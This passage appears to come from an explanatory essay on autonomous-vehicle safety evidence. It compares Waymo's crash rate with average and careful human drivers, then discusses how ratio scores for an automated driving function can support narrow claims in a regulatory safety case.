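None of these corrections gives the crash rate of a competent and careful driver. If removing drunk, speeding and distracted drivers halved the human rate in the independent study, from 4.06 to 2.03 crashes per million miles, Waymo's rate of 1.28 would be 37 per cent lower instead of 68 per cent. Waymo would lose its advantage if careful drivers had less than about a third of the average crash rate. Companies usually compare their cars with average drivers because police data describe average drivers, but the UN rules refer to a competent and careful one.

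A good crash record also belongs to the cars and cities that produced it, so a second company cannot borrow Waymo's.

### Where ratio scores fit in a safety case

Ratio scores are most useful in a safety case when each one supports a narrow claim. For example, a manufacturer may want to claim that an updated ADF corners no harder than the approved version. It can run both versions on the same 1,460 roads, repeat each run to measure chance variation, and list the roads on which the new version scores clearly lower. The reference value cancels out of this comparison as long as the scores are not clipped. Manufacturers need such comparisons because, as Consumer Reports stresses, safety claims must stay valid as the software changes.

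Scores can also help set the conditions under which the car may drive. The Aachen ADF failed in left curves with a radius below about 177 m when the lanes were 3.5 m wide. A manufacturer might exclude curves with a radius below 250 m from the permitted roads, then use falling scores near that limit to decide where to test on a track. It would base its claim to the authority on completed drives and use the scores to show how much margin the car had.

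To use a score, an authority also needs the measured value, the source of the reference, the number of failed runs, and the worst result as well as the average. The manufacturer should choose the reference before the test and explain why it suits a car without a driver. Comfort scores also have a small role, because a passenger who falls during a harsh stop has been harmed even if the car hit nothing.

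A composite score is harder to place, because a safety case needs separate evidence for each claim.
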